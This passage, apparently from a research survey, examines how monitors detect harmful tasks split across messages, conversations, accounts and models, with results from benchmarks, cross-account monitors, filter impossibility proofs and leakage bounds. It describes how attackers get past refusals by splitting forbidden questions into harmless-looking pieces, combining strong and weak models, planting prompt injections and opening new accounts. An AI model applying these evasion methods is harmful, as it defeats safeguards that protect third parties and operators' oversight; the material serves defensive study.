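The labels are uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 followed written instructions to label the first harmful commitment in each split task. When GPT-5.6 Sol labeled 40 of the same transcripts, it chose the same message in 27. Most of their disagreements were about whether a given action was harmful at all. Claude Opus 5 found no concretely harmful action in 105 of the 1,164 harmful transcripts, so the timing results exclude them.

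The 10% limit on false positives is a more serious problem for an operator. If one conversation in 10,000 is an attack, a monitor that catches 94% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless conversations would flag more than 1,000 harmless conversations for every attack it caught. A stricter limit would help, but at 2%, five of the six main combinations of monitor and attack type with Gemma 4 had no usable threshold, because too many harmless transcripts got the highest possible score. The harmless transcripts are multi-step tasks structured like the attacks, so a monitor might do better on everyday traffic, but it would have to do far better to run without constant human review.

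### Judging the content or the action

In the table, even a monitor with no memory reached an AUC of 0.90. This is possible because some steps in these transcripts are harmful in themselves, such as logging in with a stolen password, and a monitor can recognize them from a single message. Still, on all nine models that ran both versions, the monitor that rated the aim of the whole conversation had a higher AUC on split tasks than the one that read a single message.

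Designers must still decide what a monitor with memory should rate. With one prompt in the benchmark, the monitor rates how malicious the overall intention of the tasks is, which is a judgement about content. With another, it sees the same conversation but rates how malicious the agent's current action is. On split tasks, the two prompts distinguished harmful transcripts from harmless ones almost equally well, with AUCs of 0.96 and 0.95.

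The two monitors performed very differently on prompt injections. All of these transcripts contain the attacker's hidden instruction, including the harmless ones, in which the agent ignores it. With Gemma 4 26B, the monitor that judged content reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it. It gave 63% of the harmless transcripts the highest possible score, and its AUC was 0.52, hardly better than guessing. The monitor that judged the agent's action had an AUC of 0.985. The gap was smaller with a very small model, Qwen3.5 2B, where the AUCs were 0.71 and 0.81.

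DecomposedHarm's prompts also did little better than chance on injections, though their designers wrote them for a different attack. An operator who knows that the danger comes only from users could still use them. Judging actions doesn't require the operator to know where an attack will come from.

The refused conversations also test this distinction. Pramod and colleagues made three copies of each of 548 harmful transcripts, cut each copy off at a different point, and had the agent refuse to continue. In the copies that stop at the first harmful commitment, the agent has not done anything harmful. Monitors that judged the agent's action still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies on most models, because of the preparation that came before the refusal. The monitor that judged content flagged 82% to 99% of them with nine of the ten models that ran it, and it usually scored the refusal itself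 between 8 and 9.3 out of 10. In effect, an agent that declines because a request looks like fraud adds to the evidence that the user intends harm.

Pramod and colleagues count all these flags as false positives because the agent never acted. An operator looking for malicious users would count many of them as successes. The correct classification depends on whether the restricted category covers harmful acts or harmful intentions, and the benchmark's definition covers only acts.

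### When a permitted series becomes a forbidden one

The phishing conversation offers at least five places to draw the line:

| The series becomes forbidden when | Message |
|---|---|
| an observer can tell what the user is trying to do | perhaps 14 |
| the agent first commits to something harmful in itself | 25 |
| the user makes the last request that the overall aim needs | 66 |
| the agent commits to the overall aim | 67 |
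| the agent carries it out | 68 |

Drawing the line at message 14 applies a recognition rule to the series. *TRACE* (2026), a study of multi-turn attacks, gives a guard model such a rule, under which a harmless-looking message counts as unsafe "if the conversation trajectory is steering toward harmful content." The rule sets no minimum for how far the conversation must have gone or for the model's confidence.

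Intentions often become clear well before any harm occurs. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 belongs to a thief who asks for every step of the bakery's recipe, and that each step appears in 2% of honest conversations, independently of the others. After *k* different steps, the probability that the user is the thief is

0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.02ᵏ).

This gives a probability of about 0.5% after one step that the user is trying to steal the recipe, 20% after two, 93% after three and 99.8% after four. The steps are not independent, so the true probabilities would rise more slowly. A monitor that stops the conversation at the third step is probably right about the user, although three steps aren't enough to make the cake. The flag is on time if the bakery has forbidden attempts to steal the recipe, but early if it has forbidden only the disclosure of the whole recipe, and about 7%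 of the people it stops are honest.

Drawing the line at message 25 avoids guesses about intention and lets the operator explain the decision to the user by pointing to a particular act. But this solves a slightly different problem, because sending a phishing email was never a permitted step. When every step is permitted, the agent's first harmful commitment is to the overall aim. This was the case in 423 of the 1,059 harmful split tasks with a labelled window. In those tasks, the window opens only when the agent is about to finish, so the monitor has hardly any time to act.

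DecomposedHarm places its mark at roughly message 66. This corresponds to a recovery rule, because by then the user has asked for everything the aim requires. A monitor applying such a rule during a live conversation would have to know the complete set of steps in advance, but an attacker can choose a different set each time.

These rules need not exclude one another if the monitor has more than one response available. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *StepSafe*, trained a monitor that can let an agent continue, stop it, or pause it to ask a clarifying question. Their window opens sooner than the Oxford one, at the first step where the risk is visible, and closes at the last step where intervening still prevents the harm. Between them is the boundary, the step that actually breaks the rules. During training, the monitor gets different rewards depending on where it is in the task:

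| Stage | Continue | Ask | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any sign of risk | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Risk visible, boundary still ahead | −1 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Last step where the harm is preventable | −1 | −1 | +1 |

In the phishing conversation, a monitor trained this way should presumably ask a question at message 14, where the Oxford benchmark gives no credit for a flag. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) takes a similar approach for chatbots with a monitor called TrajSafe. Its responses range from no intervention to an explicit refusal, with questions about the user's intent and changes to the content of an answer in between.

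Gu and colleagues tested their monitor on 4,033 transcripts from five collections, which cover many kinds of agent misbehaviour besides split tasks. They compared it with general-purpose models that they prompted to do the same job:

| Monitor | Harmful transcripts with no intervention in time | Harmless transcripts interrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 17.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 11.5% |
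| StepSafe, 8 billion parameters | 21.7% | 25.2% |
| StepSafe, 4 billion parameters | 27.6% | 20.0% |

In 29.3% of 1,260 harmful transcripts with at least one earlier step, the larger StepSafe model first intervened at the last preventable step, more often than any other open monitor in the comparison. Many of its other interventions came one step sooner, which still stops the harm and blocks at most one harmless action.

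A question inconveniences an honest user less than a refusal does, so an operator could tolerate more questions than refusals. However, we cannot tell from the recorded transcripts how users would reply. An attacker who wants a sample phishing email can give the same explanation as an honest security trainer.

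## Requests spread over many conversations, accounts and models

The monitors described so far can read every step of a split task, because the user makes all the requests in one conversation. If the thief opens a new conversation for each step of the bakery's recipe, the service has to work out which requests belong together before it can judge them. It can group them by account, but the thief may use several accounts or get some steps from another company's model.

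*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) mentions the case of the person who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025. That person had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of certain ammunition, and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. A hunter could easily ask about the ammunition, and a holidaymaker about the fireworks.

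### Questions worth splitting

Brown and colleagues developed Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses (BSD), a procedure for producing test questions that measure what an attacker gains by splitting a question. Each question had to be one that strong models with safety training refuse. If a model answers a question asked outright, an attacker has no need to split it, and a monitor has no splitting to detect. Existing collections often failed this condition. For example, two Claude models answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a leading collection about dangerous knowledge.

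The questions also had to be too hard for weak models that lack safety training and that attackers can run on their own computers. Otherwise the strong model's answers would add no danger. Finally, several strong models willing to answer had to give the same answer, which the researchers took as a sign that it was correct.

Few questions met all these conditions. GPT-4.1 rewrote WMDP questions into 4,800 more dangerous ones. The willing models agreed on the answers to 4,042 of them, and safety-trained models refused 1,227 of those. After the researchers removed the ones that weak models could answer, 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions remained.

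The researchers define uplift as

Δ = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak),

where *r*(attack) is the share of questions the attacker gets right with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model gets right alone. In the attack, the weak model split each question, collected the strong model's answers to the pieces and combined them. The table gives the share of the biology questions that attackers got right:

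| Strong model | Asked outright | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0% | 67.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| o3-mini | 77.7% | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 56.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7% | 88.7% | 82.0% |
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 18.7% | 50.6% |

Splitting outperformed the best jailbreak by the widest margin on GPT-5, the model that resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces and declined the rest, so many of the pieces cannot have looked entirely innocent.

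The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% overstates the uplift, because the right baseline is the weak model's score, which was about the same as random guessing on these multiple-choice questions. If the questions kept the four options of the original collection, guessing would get 25% right, and the uplift from GPT-5 would be about 26 percentage points.

Accuracy fell when the researchers split WMDP questions that a strong model would have answered anyway, so the gain on the refused questions came from information that the strong model would otherwise have withheld. However, fifty questions is a small sample, and models that agree on an answer can all be wrong.

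### A memory for each user

Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could detect the split questions. They gave Llama Guard 3, a guard model, one request at a time, and it had to classify whether each was derived from the refused questions or from WMDP questions, which cover similar subjects. Its AUC was 0.71 for jailbreaks but only 0.60 for pieces of split questions (0.5 is random guessing). Training it on examples of the same attacks raised these figures to 0.89 and 0.76.

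The researchers next assumed that the service could trace every request to one user. A monitor that kept only the most recent requests did well when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker mixed in many ordinary ones. They instead used a buffer that holds up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests, however old they are. A language model reads the buffer and decides whether the user is harmful.

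In tests on histories of 10 to 400 requests, the buffer raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86. The trained Llama Guard, a much smaller model, improved only from 0.76 to 0.79. Mixing in harmless requests could still raise the false positive rate considerably for every classifier in the study.

A buffer of this kind can also make honest users look worse than they are. If 5% of a chemist's 400 requests look suspicious, a buffer of 30 requests will contain all 20 of them, while a random sample of 30 would contain one or two. The model that reads the buffer has to account for this selection.

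The pieces of a well-split task may not look suspicious, in which case the buffer would not keep them. *Magnet* (2026) recommends tracking what a user has gradually enabled the system to produce, separately from what the user seems to intend. This is close to applying a recovery rule to a whole account, or limiting the total information a user receives. But honest users also build up capabilities, and a computer security student may collect every piece of an attack without planning one.

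### One harmful account in 100,000

Real services have far more harmless users than harmful ones, so even a monitor much better than the buffer would be wrong about most of the accounts it flags.

Suppose one account in 100,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful accounts with a false positive rate of 1%. Let *p* be the share of accounts that are harmful, *t* the share of those that the monitor catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The probability that a flagged account is harmful is

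*pt* / (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*) = 0.000009 / (0.000009 + 0.0099999) ≈ 0.0009,

or about 1 in 1,100.

A service with 10 million accounts would have 100 harmful ones. The monitor would flag 90 of those, along with 99,999 honest accounts. Even if it caught all 100, only about 1 flag in 1,000 would be correct. For half of the flags to be correct, the monitor would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 111,000.

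Security researchers have known about this problem for a long time. Sun and colleagues cite Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper, *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection*, about programs that look for break-ins on computer networks.

More checks can reduce false alarms. If a second check had the same error rates as the monitor and its errors were independent, 81 harmful accounts and about 1,000 honest ones would still be flagged, or 1 harmful account in 13. A third check of the same kind would leave about 73 harmful accounts and 10 honest ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because all the checks use the same requests. A virologist whose questions trigger the monitor will probably trigger the second check too. The service could use the monitor's flags to select accounts for review, but if it closed every account the monitor flagged, it would lose about 1,100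 honest customers for each attacker it removed.

The share of harmful accounts in this example is an assumption. If a service concentrates on a smaller group in which attackers are more common, such as new accounts that use stolen payment cards, a larger share of its flags will be correct.

### Comparing requests across accounts

An attacker with several accounts can defeat a monitor that remembers each account separately. In May 2026, several of the BSD researchers published a monitor that looks for related requests from different accounts. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, describe how it works:

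1. An ordinary monitor gives each request a score for suspicion.
2. A second program converts the request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests from any account.
3. When a request is suspicious enough, or its group has accumulated enough suspicion, a language model reads the most suspicious requests in the group together.
4. The language model decides whether to allow the new request.

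Because the last two steps are rare, about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid split cyberattacks among ordinary conversations and compared this monitor with one that judges each conversation alone. They counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any harmful request in it.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
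|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | one conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

With 100 harmless conversations per harmful one, the new monitor could also catch 85% of attacks, but it then refused 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary monitor at the same catch rate. These error rates are high for a commercial service. If errors were independent, a false positive rate of 1.47% per conversation would give a customer about a 50% chance of at least one wrongful refusal in 50 conversations.

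Six people then attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They found that ambiguous requests could stay in a group's memory too long and cause false alarms, so the researchers changed the design. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because attackers tend to try variations of the same prompt from different accounts. The researchers conclude that the monitor helps against distributed attacks but does not solve the problem.

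*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the service has no reliable account information. Its program learns to group requests that serve the same harmful aim even when their subjects differ. This could easily put honest users with related interests in the same group, so a second model without this training acts as a check. In the paper's tests, TwinGate detected more than 76% of harmful aims with a false positive rate below 0.2%.

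### When the requests look the same

In August 2026, a team with the same lead author reported much worse results from a harder test. Sun and colleagues collected 91 harmful programming tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions the attackers needed. Defences were allowed to refuse at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated ones. Within these limits, TwinGate and an adapted version of the monitor that compares accounts stopped no attacks in the main test. The best of the eight practical defences stopped 2.4%. On kinds of tasks new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt, and all succeeded by the second.

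The monitors' understanding of the requests was only part of the problem. If three accounts ask a chatbot for three different steps of the bakery's recipe, they may belong to three cooks or to one thief, and the requests may be identical in both cases. The only difference is where the answers go, which the service cannot see. Sun and colleagues prove that no model, however capable, can detect this difference from the requests alone.

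A monitor in this position can still stop the thief by blocking one necessary step for everybody. The cheapest choice is the step that honest cooks request least. Suppose *d* honest requests for that step arrive during the theft, and the monitor is willing to block *B* of them on average. If the thief has one attempt and looks just like an honest cook, the lowest chance of success the monitor can impose is

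1 − *B*/*d*, for *B* up to *d*.

If there are ten honest requests for the step, the monitor has to block five of them on average to halve the thief's chances, and all ten to reduce those chances to zero.

Sun and colleagues also tested a program that knew exactly which function each request supplied. When it counted functions across all users, it stopped every attack but refused 22% of the harmless requests for the same functions in the main test. When it counted them separately for each visible account, attackers with new accounts always succeeded.

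Account history is useful if honest users return under accounts the service recognises while attackers use new ones. In the most favourable case, an ideal monitor could stop every attack on the first attempt while refusing about 0.8% of harmless requests. But at a similar refusal rate, attackers succeeded 37% of the time when allowed two attempts and 92% when allowed sixteen.

These results depend on how many honest users want the same pieces, a number the researchers set for the experiment. If almost no honest users request a step, blocking it does little harm. If many do, the service needs evidence from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between accounts, a cost for creating new ones, or control over what people can do with the answers.

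### Models that are safe separately

Even a complete record of someone's requests to one company may contain nothing harmful, because another model can supply the harmful part. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024; published at ICML 2025) tested this in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* by pairing capable models that refused harmful work with weaker but more willing ones.

One experiment tested whether models could write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B each succeeded in at most about 3% of cases alone, but in 43% together. Claude 3 Opus, the stronger model, did the difficult but harmless work, and Llama 2 70B did the easy part that made the result harmful. The gain was smaller with Mistral 7B, another weak model, which succeeded 24% of the time alone and 50% with Claude 3 Opus.

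GPT-4 graded the programs, the models are now old, and a better jailbreak might have got more help from the strong model directly. But the success rate generally rose when Jones and colleagues replaced either model with a more capable one, and BSD later found substantial uplift on questions chosen to be too hard for the weak model.

A safety test usually examines one model. Let *r*(*o*) = 1 if an output *o* is harmful and 0 if it is not. A model *m* passes if

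*r*(*m*(*x*)) = 0 for every prompt *x* in the test.

An attacker can use any model in a set *M* and give one model's output to another, so the attacker's success depends on the whole set. Each model can pass the test while some combination of them produces an output with *r*(*o*) = 1.

It is difficult to define a restricted category for one model because the danger of its answers can depend on what other models can do. A company might correctly judge in January that its model's help with a programming task adds no danger. If somebody else releases a small model in June that can turn that help into a working attack, the company's model contributes more to the harm even though it has not changed. Jones and colleagues say that developers should keep reassessing released models as new ones appear, and that reducing misuse requires "new definitions of safety".

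Extending the category to all of one company's products would not cover a weak model that the attacker runs on their own computer. The company could forbid the harmless half of the task, but that half may be ordinary programming. A contribution rule, which is based on how much the strong model's work helps the attacker, describes the danger better because it applies even when that model's output is harmless. But to apply the rule, the company has to know what other models can do and weigh the attacker's gain against the work's value to everyone else.

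Linking accounts does not solve this problem either. If the attacker needs only one harmless answer from the strong model, that model's monitor has no other requests to link. As with DNA orders split between suppliers, each company may be right that its own part looks harmless.

### How companies link requests now

Companies already make some decisions about accounts instead of single conversations. OpenAI reviews accounts that repeatedly trigger its monitors. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 1.45 million banned accounts for July to December 2025. These bans cover violations of any of several policies, including the rules on which countries may use the service, so the total does not show how many attackers had split their requests.

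Investigators can also search past traffic for connections, and they can use slower methods because no user is waiting for an answer. In 2025, attackers used Claude against about thirty organisations and divided the work into tasks that looked innocent. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues report that Anthropic discovered the operation by connecting evidence from separate sessions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations, ranging from scams and surveillance to biological misuse, that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. McPhillips (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, reported that Anthropic had blocked several accounts whose activity could support bioweapons.

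Investigations can come too late to prevent harm. One espionage group in Anthropic's report stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. Closing the group's accounts could still stop further attacks, and the evidence may help Anthropic improve its safeguards and recognise the same people if they return.

Identity checks make new accounts harder for an attacker to open. Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, some users have to show a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Organisations have to provide their legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic asks for verification before it grants access to certain capabilities and during routine checks. This could help a monitor recognise several accounts belonging to one person, but the page does not mention comparing accounts in this way. It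 says only that verification data is used to confirm who a user is and to meet legal and safety obligations.

Brown and colleagues suggest that AI companies could also benefit from the identity checks banks already make, for example by requiring a verified payment method. They add that creating and switching between many accounts may itself leave a suspicious pattern.

Cooperation between companies is less developed, and some commitments to share information are loose. Anthropic says it shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI a score of 25% for information sharing, partly because xAI says in its framework that it "may" provide information. *AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that the US Department of Homeland Security set up a centre where AI developers, data-centre operators and security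 agencies can exchange information about threats. The government's AI Action Plan proposes a similar centre, but only for critical infrastructure sectors that use AI.

Such a centre could warn one company about an attacker another has already identified. It would be less useful against a split task that no company has noticed. To find such a task, companies would have to compare requests that looked harmless to each of them, which would expose far more conversations from honest users.

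### Privacy and wrong links

Anthropic's identity checks have already led to objections. TechRadar's *Claude wants your passport as identity verification to access certain capabilities* reports that users worry about what will happen to their stored data. The checks also involve facial measurements, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*, and this biometric data is harder to replace than a password if it leaks.

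ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reports a wider concern that sensitive identity data is accumulating at a few verification companies. It adds that Anthropic has not said what share of users will have to verify.

Anthropic replies that it asks for the minimum information necessary and does not train models on it. Persona, the verification company, holds the documents and selfies, but Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, such as during an appeal. Persona may use the data only for verification and fraud prevention. These limits address fears about training and advertising, but the data could still leak from Persona, and the exception for valid legal demands may matter to a dissident or a journalist's source.

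A monitor may also link users to someone else's requests. A class of students may ask for different parts of the same exercise, and colleagues in a laboratory may divide a project and combine the answers, just as an attacker would. Even when requests are correctly linked to an account, someone other than its owner may have sent them. Anthropic describes criminals who stole a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A monitor that tracked only the account could have attributed those attacks to the victim.

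Anthropic lets users appeal if they think they were banned wrongly, and gives them several attempts if an identity check fails. An appeal can correct a mistake, but the user may lose access in the meantime. A service could first respond to a flag with human review or an identity check, and ban accounts only on stronger evidence. But in the example with one harmful account in 100,000, if the service checked the identity of every flagged user, about 1,100 honest people would be asked for a passport for every attacker who was.

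Sun and colleagues mention privacy-preserving credentials as another possible source of evidence. In principle, such a credential could let people prove to the AI company that they have only one account, without revealing their names. This would make it harder for one attacker to pose as many users. But two people with one account each could still combine their answers outside the service.

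## Measuring leaked information instead of judging each answer

Two people can combine answers outside a service into something harmful, even if each answer is harmless and the service judged each one correctly. In 2023 Glukhov and colleagues argued more broadly that no filter that judges a language model's text by its meaning can be complete. A year later several of the same researchers proposed limiting how much an attacker learns from a whole set of answers, instead of judging each answer separately.

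### Judging text by meaning or by form

Glukhov and colleagues define censorship as any method of enforcing rules on a model's inputs or outputs. Semantic censorship restricts text by its meaning, as in a ban on instructions for tax fraud. Syntactic censorship restricts text by its form, as in a ban on every word in a fixed list of slurs. A program can enforce the list by searching for the words, but it will miss misspelled slurs, which are still offensive. Operators therefore rely mostly on filters designed to classify text by its meaning.

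The argument against such filters begins with answers that contain computer programs. It makes four assumptions:

- The operator judges a program by what it does when it runs, however the code is written.
- The operator permits some behaviour and forbids other behaviour.
- Programs can have any length and use unlimited memory.
- The filter must always reach a verdict, and the verdict must always be right.

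Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every other program, whether that program will eventually finish or run forever. A simplified version of the argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose a perfect filter exists for the rule "no program may delete the user's files".
2. Take any program *Q* that only calculates and never touches a file. Write a new program that runs *Q* and deletes the files once *Q* has finished.
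3. The new program deletes the files if *Q* finishes, and never deletes them if *Q* runs forever.
4. The filter's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether *Q* finishes.
5. Since this works for every *Q*, the filter could do what Turing proved impossible. No perfect filter exists.

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice extended this result to every property of a program's input-output behaviour that some programs have and others lack. Glukhov and colleagues apply Rice's theorem to filters.

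They acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to real systems, which have limited memory and give answers of limited length. Because the possible answers are finite, someone could in principle list the right verdict for each one. But the list would be impossibly long, and they cite the history of virus detection as evidence that judging programs is hard in practice too.

### Codes and combinations

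Another of their arguments does cover answers of limited length. If a text is forbidden, a coded version of it should also be forbidden for anyone who can decode it. But a filter whose only input is the answer has no information about which codes the user knows, and any permitted text stands for a forbidden one in some code. If the model can apply whatever code the user chooses, a consistent filter has to permit everything or nothing.

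A filter that reads the request as well as the response, such as Anthropic's exchange classifier, may notice the user explaining a code. Glukhov and colleagues concede that their strict result does not cover such filters.

The proof also allows a code in which the word "yes" stands for the bakery's entire recipe. But the code book must then contain the recipe, so a user who owns the book already has it. The word "yes" tells that user, at most, which entry is the right one. How much a message reveals depends on how many possibilities it rules out for the reader.

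The argument about combining permitted parts applies to any forbidden text with a known structure and doesn't depend on meaning. Glukhov and colleagues give the example of ransomware, a program that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Its separate functions are ordinary programming, so each one can satisfy every rule about form or meaning.

An operator could avoid this problem by limiting the model to a short list of approved answers and checking every combination in advance. But 1,000 approved answers already make about 8 trillion sets of five to check. Glukhov and colleagues also admit that a model limited in this way would be little more than a lookup table.

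### Filters that only have to make misuse rare

These proofs concern perfect filters, but most operators would settle for one that makes misuse rare or difficult. In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what the undecidability argument implies for imperfect filters. For a model that could output any text, a perfect filter exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether a text breaks the rule. If no such algorithm exists, every filter misclassifies infinitely many texts, and a filter that blocks every forbidden text also blocks infinitely many permitted ones.

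Infinitely many texts can still be a tiny share of all texts, just as infinitely many whole numbers are divisible by a million but only one in a million is. Amer and colleagues stress that their theorem sets no minimum for a filter's average error. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues also concede in *Position* (2024), a revised version of the 2023 paper, that attackers may not reliably find the undecidable cases, so insisting on verifiable filters may be too conservative. But they maintain that attackers could reliably exploit codes and combinations.

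Amer and colleagues recommend writing rules about meaning or effect as a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. Makers of safes do something similar when they rate a safe to resist an attack with tools for, say, 30 minutes, rather than promising that nobody can open it.

The statement has to include the adversary because attackers choose what to send and can try again. If each turn of a conversation is safe with probability *p*, independently of the others, then *k* turns are all safe with probability *p*ᵏ. At 99% per turn, that is about 37% for 100 turns. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) shows that avoiding this decay requires further assumptions about how the system behaves from turn to turn. Attackers also learn from refusals. In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, an attacker who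 adapted to the service's decisions to allow or block succeeded 99.4% of the time, compared with 47.2% for one who used a fixed approach.

The amount of compute a filter uses also matters. In *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that some models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that uses much less compute than the model. They constructed such a model for the proof, and an earlier version of the work, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), acknowledges that the model's behaviour may be contrived. But companies use guard models far smaller than the models they protect. In a small test of two of these guard models, one let through 34% of 1,097 known jailbreak prompts and the other let through 79%. The proof applies only to filters outside the model, so it does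 not cover a probe like Anthropic's, which reads Claude's activations.

A filter can therefore be useful without being perfect. The argument about combinations is harder to answer by citing an error rate, because an attacker can succeed even when the filter makes no errors.

### How sure the attacker becomes

*Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024) changes what counts as a successful attack. A security adversary succeeds by getting the model to produce a forbidden text. An attacker who splits up a forbidden question is instead an inferential adversary, who succeeds by working out the answer, whatever texts the model produces along the way.

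Let *q* be the forbidden question, *a*\* its correct answer, and *h* everything the attacker has collected from the model. Write *p*(*a*\* | *q*) for the attacker's confidence in the correct answer beforehand and *p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) for the confidence afterwards. The impermissible information leakage is

*p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) × log₂ [ *p*(*a*\* | *h*, *q*) / *p*(*a*\* | *q*) ].

The logarithm measures how many times more confident the attacker has become, and with base 2 the result is in bits. The factor in front gives more weight to attackers who end up nearly certain. Confidence rises ninefold both for an attacker who goes from 10% to 90% and for one who goes from 0.1% to 0.9%, but the leakage is 2.85 bits for the first and 0.03 bits for the second.

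The measure counts only increases in the attacker's confidence in forbidden answers. If the model's replies convince the attacker of something false and harmless, that counts as a success for the defence. An attacker who was already certain of a forbidden answer cannot gain anything.

### One spice out of sixteen

Suppose the bakery's secret is which of 16 spices goes into its cake, and a thief considers all 16 equally likely. The thief poses as a customer with allergies, names eight spices and asks whether the cake contains any of them. Either answer rules out half of the options. The thief then asks about other lists, each chosen so that the answer halves the remaining options.

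| Answers so far | Spices still possible | Confidence in the right one | Bits learned | Impermissible leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 8 | 1/8 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2 | 1/2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

Measured in plain bits, every answer contributes the same amount. By Glukhov and colleagues' measure, the fourth answer adds 2.5 and the first adds 0.125, although the bakery could have given the same four answers in any order. The fourth counts for twenty times as much because the thief already has the other three, not because of its wording.

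### The bound and its price

Glukhov and colleagues define a defence that keeps the expected leakage of any single answer to at most *b*, for every attacker in some set that the operator has in mind. Over *k* answers in separate conversations, the expected total is then at most

*k* × *b* + *D*,

where *D* accounts for dependence between the answers. They suggest that *D* vanishes if all the answers follow from a single fact, as they do with the spice.

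The operator has to choose the set of attackers carefully. If the bakery considers only thieves who start from 16 options, one answer leaks 0.125 bits, and multiplying by four gives 0.5 bits, but four answers actually leak 4 bits. The simple sum gives the true total here only if the set also includes a thief who is down to two spices, for whom the next answer leaks a full bit. In effect, the operator has to judge each answer as though the reader already held the other pieces, which is why a recovery rule is so strict.

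To enforce the limit, Glukhov and colleagues propose a randomised response. The service gives its real answer with probability

*t* = *b* / *L*, or 1 if that is smaller,

and otherwise returns something uninformative, such as an empty reply. *L* is the most that any single real answer could be expected to leak. Suppose the bakery will tolerate one bit of leakage over 100 questions. Then *b* is 0.01, *L* is 1, and customers get a real answer 1% of the time.

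Glukhov and colleagues prove that, wherever the service applies this mechanism, its expected usefulness to honest customers also falls to the fraction *t* of what it was. The limit on leakage holds only on average. A thief who makes 100 attempts, moving on to a new list after each real answer, has about a 1.8% chance of getting all four real answers and learning the spice. The expected leakage is still only 0.30 bits, well within the bakery's limit.

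A more general theorem covers every defence that meets the bound. An honest user can learn at most *b* from an answer, plus an allowance for how independent the user's question is of the forbidden one and how much an attacker learns from the answer about permitted conclusions. Someone who asks about the oven temperature may lose little. A customer with a rare allergy wants the same information as the thief, so the allowance for independence is close to zero.

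### What databases do about harmless totals

People who publish statistics faced this problem long ago. A clinic might refuse to discuss individual patients but disclose that 37 of its patients have diabetes, and that 36 of its patients other than Maria do. Neither total is about one person, but together they reveal that Maria has diabetes. Removing names doesn't solve the problem either. Glukhov and colleagues recount that researchers identified people in anonymised data using unusual combinations of attributes and information published elsewhere.

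Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, limits what anyone can learn about one record. Let *D* and *D*′ be two versions of a database that differ in one person's record, and let *M* be the method for answering a query. The method is ε-differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible outputs,

P(*M*(*D*) in *S*) ≤ *e*^ε × P(*M*(*D*′) in *S*).

The clinic can achieve this for a count by adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε. If ε is 0.1, its totals are typically off by about 10, which hides a difference of one patient.

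The definition limits how far an answer can shift the odds. With an ε of 0.1, one answer multiplies the odds that Maria has diabetes by at most *e*^0.1, or about 1.105. Someone who thought the chance was 50% could raise that estimate to 52.5% at most. The values of ε add up across queries, so ten queries could raise the estimate to 73% and fifty to 99.3%. The clinic therefore sets a total budget for ε and stops answering when the queries have used it up.

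The clinic can use this budget without guessing what a reader already believed, because the limit on the odds holds for any prior belief. The budget also covers the whole database, so every query counts against it no matter who asks, and the clinic has already counted whatever readers could learn by pooling their answers.

### Budgets for a known secret

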